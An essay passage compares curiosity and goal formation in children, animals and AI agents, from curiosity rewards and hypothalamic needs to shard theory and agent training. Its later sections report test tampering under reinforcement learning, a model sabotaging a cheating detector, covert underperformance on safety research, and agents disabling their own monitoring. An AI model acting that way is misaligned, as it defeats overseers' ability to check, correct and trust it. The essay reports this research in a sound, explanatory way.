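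Finding the cause of an effect may be a better one. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents had to improve drones after seeing only those that survived, which hides the damage that destroyed the others. No agent reasoned reliably about causes. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) let agents experiment on simulated biological networks with a hidden fault. The agents could restore a network to health without identifying the fault, sometimes after collecting enough evidence to identify it. But most of the children who opened Qin's boxes also succeeded without discovering the rule. Neither study of agents tested children, so neither shows that a child would do better.

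### Whether artificial agents need curiosity

Curiosity rewards help most when ordinary rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must complete a long series of moves before scoring any points, so random actions almost never succeed. In 2018 Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it beat the average human score. Tinker and colleagues found that curiosity also helped simulated robots learn to follow commands.

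These gains don't always carry over to other tasks. In 2020 Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues compared several novelty rewards across Atari games. The rewards helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but in other games they gave no meaningful advantage over occasionally acting at random. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 without a reward for novelty. It relied on enormous amounts of practice and frequent rewards for useful steps, such as collecting gold.

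Lidayan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in Crafter. They trained two agents with curiosity rewards and one with points for staying healthy and reaching achievements. The agent trained on points did better on most measures, partly because most of the scores counted the same achievements it was rewarded for. The result is therefore better evidence that a well-chosen reward helps than that curiosity fails. All the agents needed over 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar scores, but 77% of the children in the study had already played Minecraft or something like it.

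Developers of leading language models publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether any of them use a curiosity reward. The published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, had no such reward, but it did reward correct answers and the required format. The model explored by producing several different answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. In the same year, Runpeng Dai and colleagues added a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability, which raised scores on competition mathematics by about three percentage points. So a curiosity reward can help a language model, but it isn't necessary for strong reasoning.

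GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether it has such a drive, because even an agent whose only goal was winning would have to explore. A better test could use machines like Yiu's, since the children chose differently for work and for play. Researchers could offer an agent a controllable machine and a random one when it has nothing to make, and see whether it tries either.

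## How goals form in children and in trained agents

Curiosity helps explain why a toddler opens a cupboard, but taking the biscuits or giving one to a sister depends on what the child wants. Some wants come from needs present from birth, and others develop through years of experience with other people. An AI agent can also work towards a goal for days, but its goals come from text, examples and rewards that engineers choose.

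### Needs and caregivers

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors needs such as food and water and pushes the animal to meet them. Mice seem to need company in a similar way. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their cagemates for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought when reunited, and one hour of company was enough to make up for five days of isolation.

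In mice, some neurons in the hypothalamus fired during isolation and went quiet when a companion returned. When researchers used light to activate these neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the place where the neurons had been activated, so the neurons probably make isolation unpleasant. The mice relied on touch to tell whether they had company.

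Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 that an event is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to a target. For a single need, the simplest version is

reward = |target − level before| − |target − level after|

If the target is 10 and a hungry animal is at 4, a meal worth 5 takes it to 9. Its distance from the target falls from 6 to 1, so the reward is 6 − 1 = 5. A second meal takes it to 14, which is 4 from the target, so the reward is 1 − 4 = −3. Food therefore stops being rewarding once the animal has had enough, and the animal can attend to another need.

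A newborn can't meet its own needs, so it has to become attached to someone who can. *Early Life Trauma and Attachment* describes how rat pups in their first nine days come to prefer an odour that accompanies a mild shock. This makes sense if a pup needs its mother even when she hurts it. From about day 10, according to *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* (2026), the same pairing makes a pup avoid the odour when it is alone but prefer it when its mother is present. Her presence lowers the pup's level of a stress hormone. When researchers restored the hormone, pups learned to avoid the odour even with her there.

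A caregiver can therefore change what an event teaches. Something similar may happen in children. *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma* reports that a parent's presence reduces a child's fear, stress hormones, and activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The evidence in children is only correlational.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate reactions and sends rewards to the learning part. A squirrel and a person might have similar learning rules but learn different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social status. In the same way, one program can master chess or Go depending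 on what its designers reward.

The steering part of the brain needs its own sensory processing. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, since it is often a diving bird. The visual cortex might learn to represent such shapes, but genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. Genes can instead wire the escape reaction to the superior colliculus.

No innate circuit represents debt. Byrnes thinks goals such as getting out of debt arise when innate drives interact with learned concepts. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes this account favorably and suggests that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

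The animal experiments fit the division well. Genes can wire up a response to touch directly, so a mouse can miss its cagemates without having a concept of friendship. In the rat pups, a hormone controlled by the hypothalamus determines whether the amygdala takes part in learning. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the Learning Subsystem, so the hypothalamus is steering that subsystem in a fairly literal sense.

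### Self-control in adolescence

Pursuing a distant goal also means resisting nearer temptations, an ability that develops slowly. Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, combined data from 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. The 17 tasks tested abilities such as planning, holding information in mind and stopping an automatic response. Performance improved quickly between ages 10 and 15, then more slowly, and reached adult levels at 18 to 20. The prefrontal cortex keeps losing dendritic spines until about 30, but this doesn't show that a 25-year-old lacks self-control.

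Many psychologists explain teenage risk-taking as an imbalance between two brain systems that develop on different timetables. Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*, attribute the risk-taking to one system that is highly sensitive to reward and another, for impulse control, that is still immature.

Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017), in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, object that this account mixes several traits. Sensation seeking, the attraction to new and exciting experiences, does peak in adolescence, at about 16 in girls and 19 in boys, but it tends to go with better working memory. The preference for a small reward now over a larger one later declines steadily from childhood. Acting without thinking fits the account best, but it is a serious problem for only some teenagers, and the problem often begins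 long before adolescence.

*On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* (Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues, 2021) looked for the imbalance within individuals, using surveys of 7,558 Americans aged 12 to 25. About 31% scored higher on sensation seeking than on impulse control throughout, though the gap narrowed. In the others, impulse control was about as strong as sensation seeking or stronger, and clearly stronger by adulthood. No group followed the full path that either version of the theory predicted, but the 31% used the most tobacco, marijuana and alcohol, as both versions predicted.

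The 31% figure depends heavily on the questionnaire, which had three questions for each trait. Nothing shows that a point on one scale equals a point on the other. *Mind the gap* likewise argues that the usual statistical methods fail to capture the difference between the two traits. Some teenagers probably have an imbalance that matters, but the evidence that everyone passes through one is poor. Expecting AI training to include such a stage would be a mistake.

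### Whether genes can point to a learned concept

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that a few crude, innate rewards are enough to produce the variety of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives an example. A person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile activates the person's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. If this happens often enough, the person develops a friendship "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

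Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) supports the theory with an argument about genes. Before training a network, an engineer can't write a program that will find its concept of a tree, because nobody knows where or how the network will store it. The same problem applies to genes and a concept such as death. Genes can wire a reaction to signals from the retina, whose location is predictable, but not to the thought of dying. Turner put the chance that genes can detect several such thoughts at about 3%. Turner concludes that genes can't hard-code values such as caring about one's family, so these must grow from simpler circuits.

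There is a good case that genes can't find a concept by its location in the brain. In people blind from birth, parts of the cortex take on very different functions, yet these people still care about others, so caring can't depend on a circuit that checks one spot. But genes might be able to identify a concept by when it is active. If a scream makes the heart race, the cortex can learn to predict the racing heart, and later the thought of an armed stranger may set it off. A critic of Turner's essay argues that evolution tied the newer parts of the brain to older circuits in this way. Turner replied that there was no clear evidence that this gives genes access to abstract ideas. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both require the link to be learned.

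Fears that seem innate often involve learning too. In 1989 Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys videos of other monkeys reacting with fear. The viewers learned to fear toy snakes and a toy crocodile, but not flowers or a toy rabbit. Genes seem to have made some fears easier to learn without making them innate. Fear of heights, which Byrnes lists among the innate reactions, also seems to involve learning. Joseph Campos and colleagues reported in 1992 that babies become wary of a drop after some experience of crawling. The mouse's escape from a looming shape is a better example of an innate fear, and it depends on the kind of simple cue that Turner allows.

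Imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, shows how genes can make an animal value something they can't specify in advance. In the 1980s Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn damaged a brain region that chicks need for imprinting. The chicks no longer learned to prefer a particular object, but they still preferred things that looked like a hen. Genes provide a rough template and a tendency to stay close, and the chick learns from experience which individual to become attached to. This supports shard theory's claim that simple circuits can produce complex attachments, although the template and its timing contribute more than a general reward would.

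The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory is too close to a blank slate. Miller cites a review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, with an average heritability of 0.49. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. A simple estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins)

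If a value correlates at 0.60 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins, its estimated heritability is 0.5. But this doesn't show that genes specify that value. Mathematical ability is also heritable, though the genome doesn't encode algebra. Liu's results in mice suggest how a learned value could be heritable. Two strains had similar numbers of isolation neurons, but these neurons fired more strongly in the strain that sought more company. If people differ in the same way, some will find friendship more rewarding and come to value it more.

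Miller also finds that growing up in the same family has little effect on many traits. This is harder for shard theory to explain, because a theory based on experience might lead us to expect siblings to share values. Defenders can reply that siblings have different friends and experiences, which may be true, but unless they specify in advance which experiences matter, almost any result would fit the theory.

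*Shard Theory*, a review of the psychology, raises the separate problem that the theory neglects top-down influences on learning. For example, someone might stop eating meat after hearing an argument, without first being rewarded for it.

### How a language model becomes an agent

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) suggests that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and then connect to low-level rewards. Developers train language-model agents in roughly the same order, first on language and then with rewards.

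A language model learns many concepts related to goals during pretraining. Text is full of people making plans, breaking promises and explaining their choices, and predicting it well requires keeping track of what each person is trying to do. But no single goal governs what the resulting model writes. It can continue a story about a thief as easily as one about a nurse.

Instruction tuning then makes one role the default. In 2022 OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good replies, and then further trained them with reinforcement learning from people's rankings of answers. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The extra training was tiny compared with pretraining, so it probably brought out existing abilities more than it created new ones.

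The model also needs tools to act. A surrounding program runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. Developers can first fine-tune the model on example sessions. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025, on simulated sessions that used more than 20,000 invented tools and 3,000 real ones.

The model is next trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose it makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.25. A common method credits everything the model wrote in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's reward minus the average, which is 0.75 for a successful attempt and −0.25 for a failed one. If one of the successful attempts passed because the model altered the tests, the tampering gets the same credit as an honest repair. The reward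 for passing also stays the same however often the model succeeds, whereas food becomes less rewarding to an animal that has eaten enough.

### Long tasks and unintended habits

Agents trained in broadly this way can now finish substantial jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, which took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

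Training can also produce habits that nobody intended. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had not rewarded. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

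*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a problem that OpenAI found but had not deliberately created. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Its output did not indicate that the work was worse. The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

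In both cases, training shaped behaviour beyond the actions that earned reward. This fits shard theory in one respect, but it doesn't show that a network contains separate shards. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* calls the theory incomplete, partly because one influence might come to dominate the others. This may be especially likely in an agent that reasons at length about its actions.

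### Competence without an infancy

The long-task results show that an agent can pursue a complicated goal without first going through infancy in a body. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* summarises Byrnes's view that language models have large gaps in long, independent work. The results make that view largely outdated, but gaps remain, since Claude Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on most projects.

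Bodily experience could still matter for physical skills, which freelance computer work doesn't test. And although language models have no infancy, they learn from text by people who had bodies and childhoods, so they may still depend on what those people learned as infants.

Their success also supports Byrnes's claim that social instincts aren't necessary for intelligence. His evidence is that some sociopaths understand the world and other people well but seem to lack the usual instincts. An AI system could likewise be competent without innate care for anyone. Kind behaviour in a language model has to come from its text and training.

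In The Transmitter, Zador warns that joining separate modules for perception, planning and action won't produce robust agency. Language-model agents are a weak test of this warning, because a single network handles most of these functions. Zador's point about balancing several aims is more relevant. Besides following a single brief, as on a freelance project, a deployed agent has to respect permissions and safety rules. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety checks. These agents could pursue the task but did not balance it properly against other requirements.

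In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that human agency is distinctive because people form joint goals and hold themselves to shared norms. In a 2006 experiment by Tomasello and colleagues, an adult played a joint game with a child or a chimpanzee, then stopped taking part. Every child, at 18 or 24 months, tried at least once to bring the adult back, but none of the chimpanzees did. An AI agent can ask a silent colleague for a reply, but it may do so only because the task requires it. A better test would be whether it keeps an agreement when breaking it would finish the task sooner and nobody has instructed it to cooperate.

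Three other differences affect how goals form. An AI agent has no metabolism, so it has no hunger or fatigue to interrupt a task. Engineers could program a similar limit, but it would be a design choice rather than a condition of survival. Many copies of a model can also run at once with the same weights, so a bad habit from training can appear in all of them, whereas even identical twins have different experiences. Finally, developers can change a reward within days of seeing a bad result, while evolution changes innate rewards over generations and parents have to work with the ones their child already has.

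### Raising an AI

*A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising “Good” Robots* (Hamburg, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) proposes modelling robots' development on childhood. The robots would have bodies and brain-like chips, learn through their own interactions instead of pretraining, and acquire helpful behaviour in stages with human guidance. They would use active inference, a method in which an agent acts to reduce its uncertainty and bring about the outcomes it prefers. In a simulation, what an agent learned from one helpful behaviour carried over to another.

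Hamburg and colleagues argue that active inference avoids the difficulty of writing a reward function because the agent has preferences instead. But someone still has to choose those preferences or the process that produces them, so the approach mostly changes how engineers express the problem.

There is better evidence that early training text can affect a language model's later behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that contained different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect remained after later training.

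Explanations can also affect what a learner takes from a rewarded act, by changing what the act means to it. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Similarly, a child who bluffs in a card game doesn't usually start lying to the family, because everyone has agreed that bluffing is part of the game.

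"Raising" an AI can be more than a figure of speech if it means choosing early experiences and explaining which behaviour is acceptable, but the term is misleading if it suggests that the model already has a child's attachment to its caregivers. A parent's smile matters to a child partly because of innate drives, whereas developers have to create whatever makes their approval matter to a model.

Raising a model also implies giving it experiences in a useful order. Researchers could test whether order matters by training two copies of a model on the same documents and tasks. One copy would see the material about good conduct early, and the other would see it spread throughout training. Both would then practise on tasks where cheating is possible. If the first copy cheated less, and its cheating spread less to other behaviour, the order of training would have made a difference.
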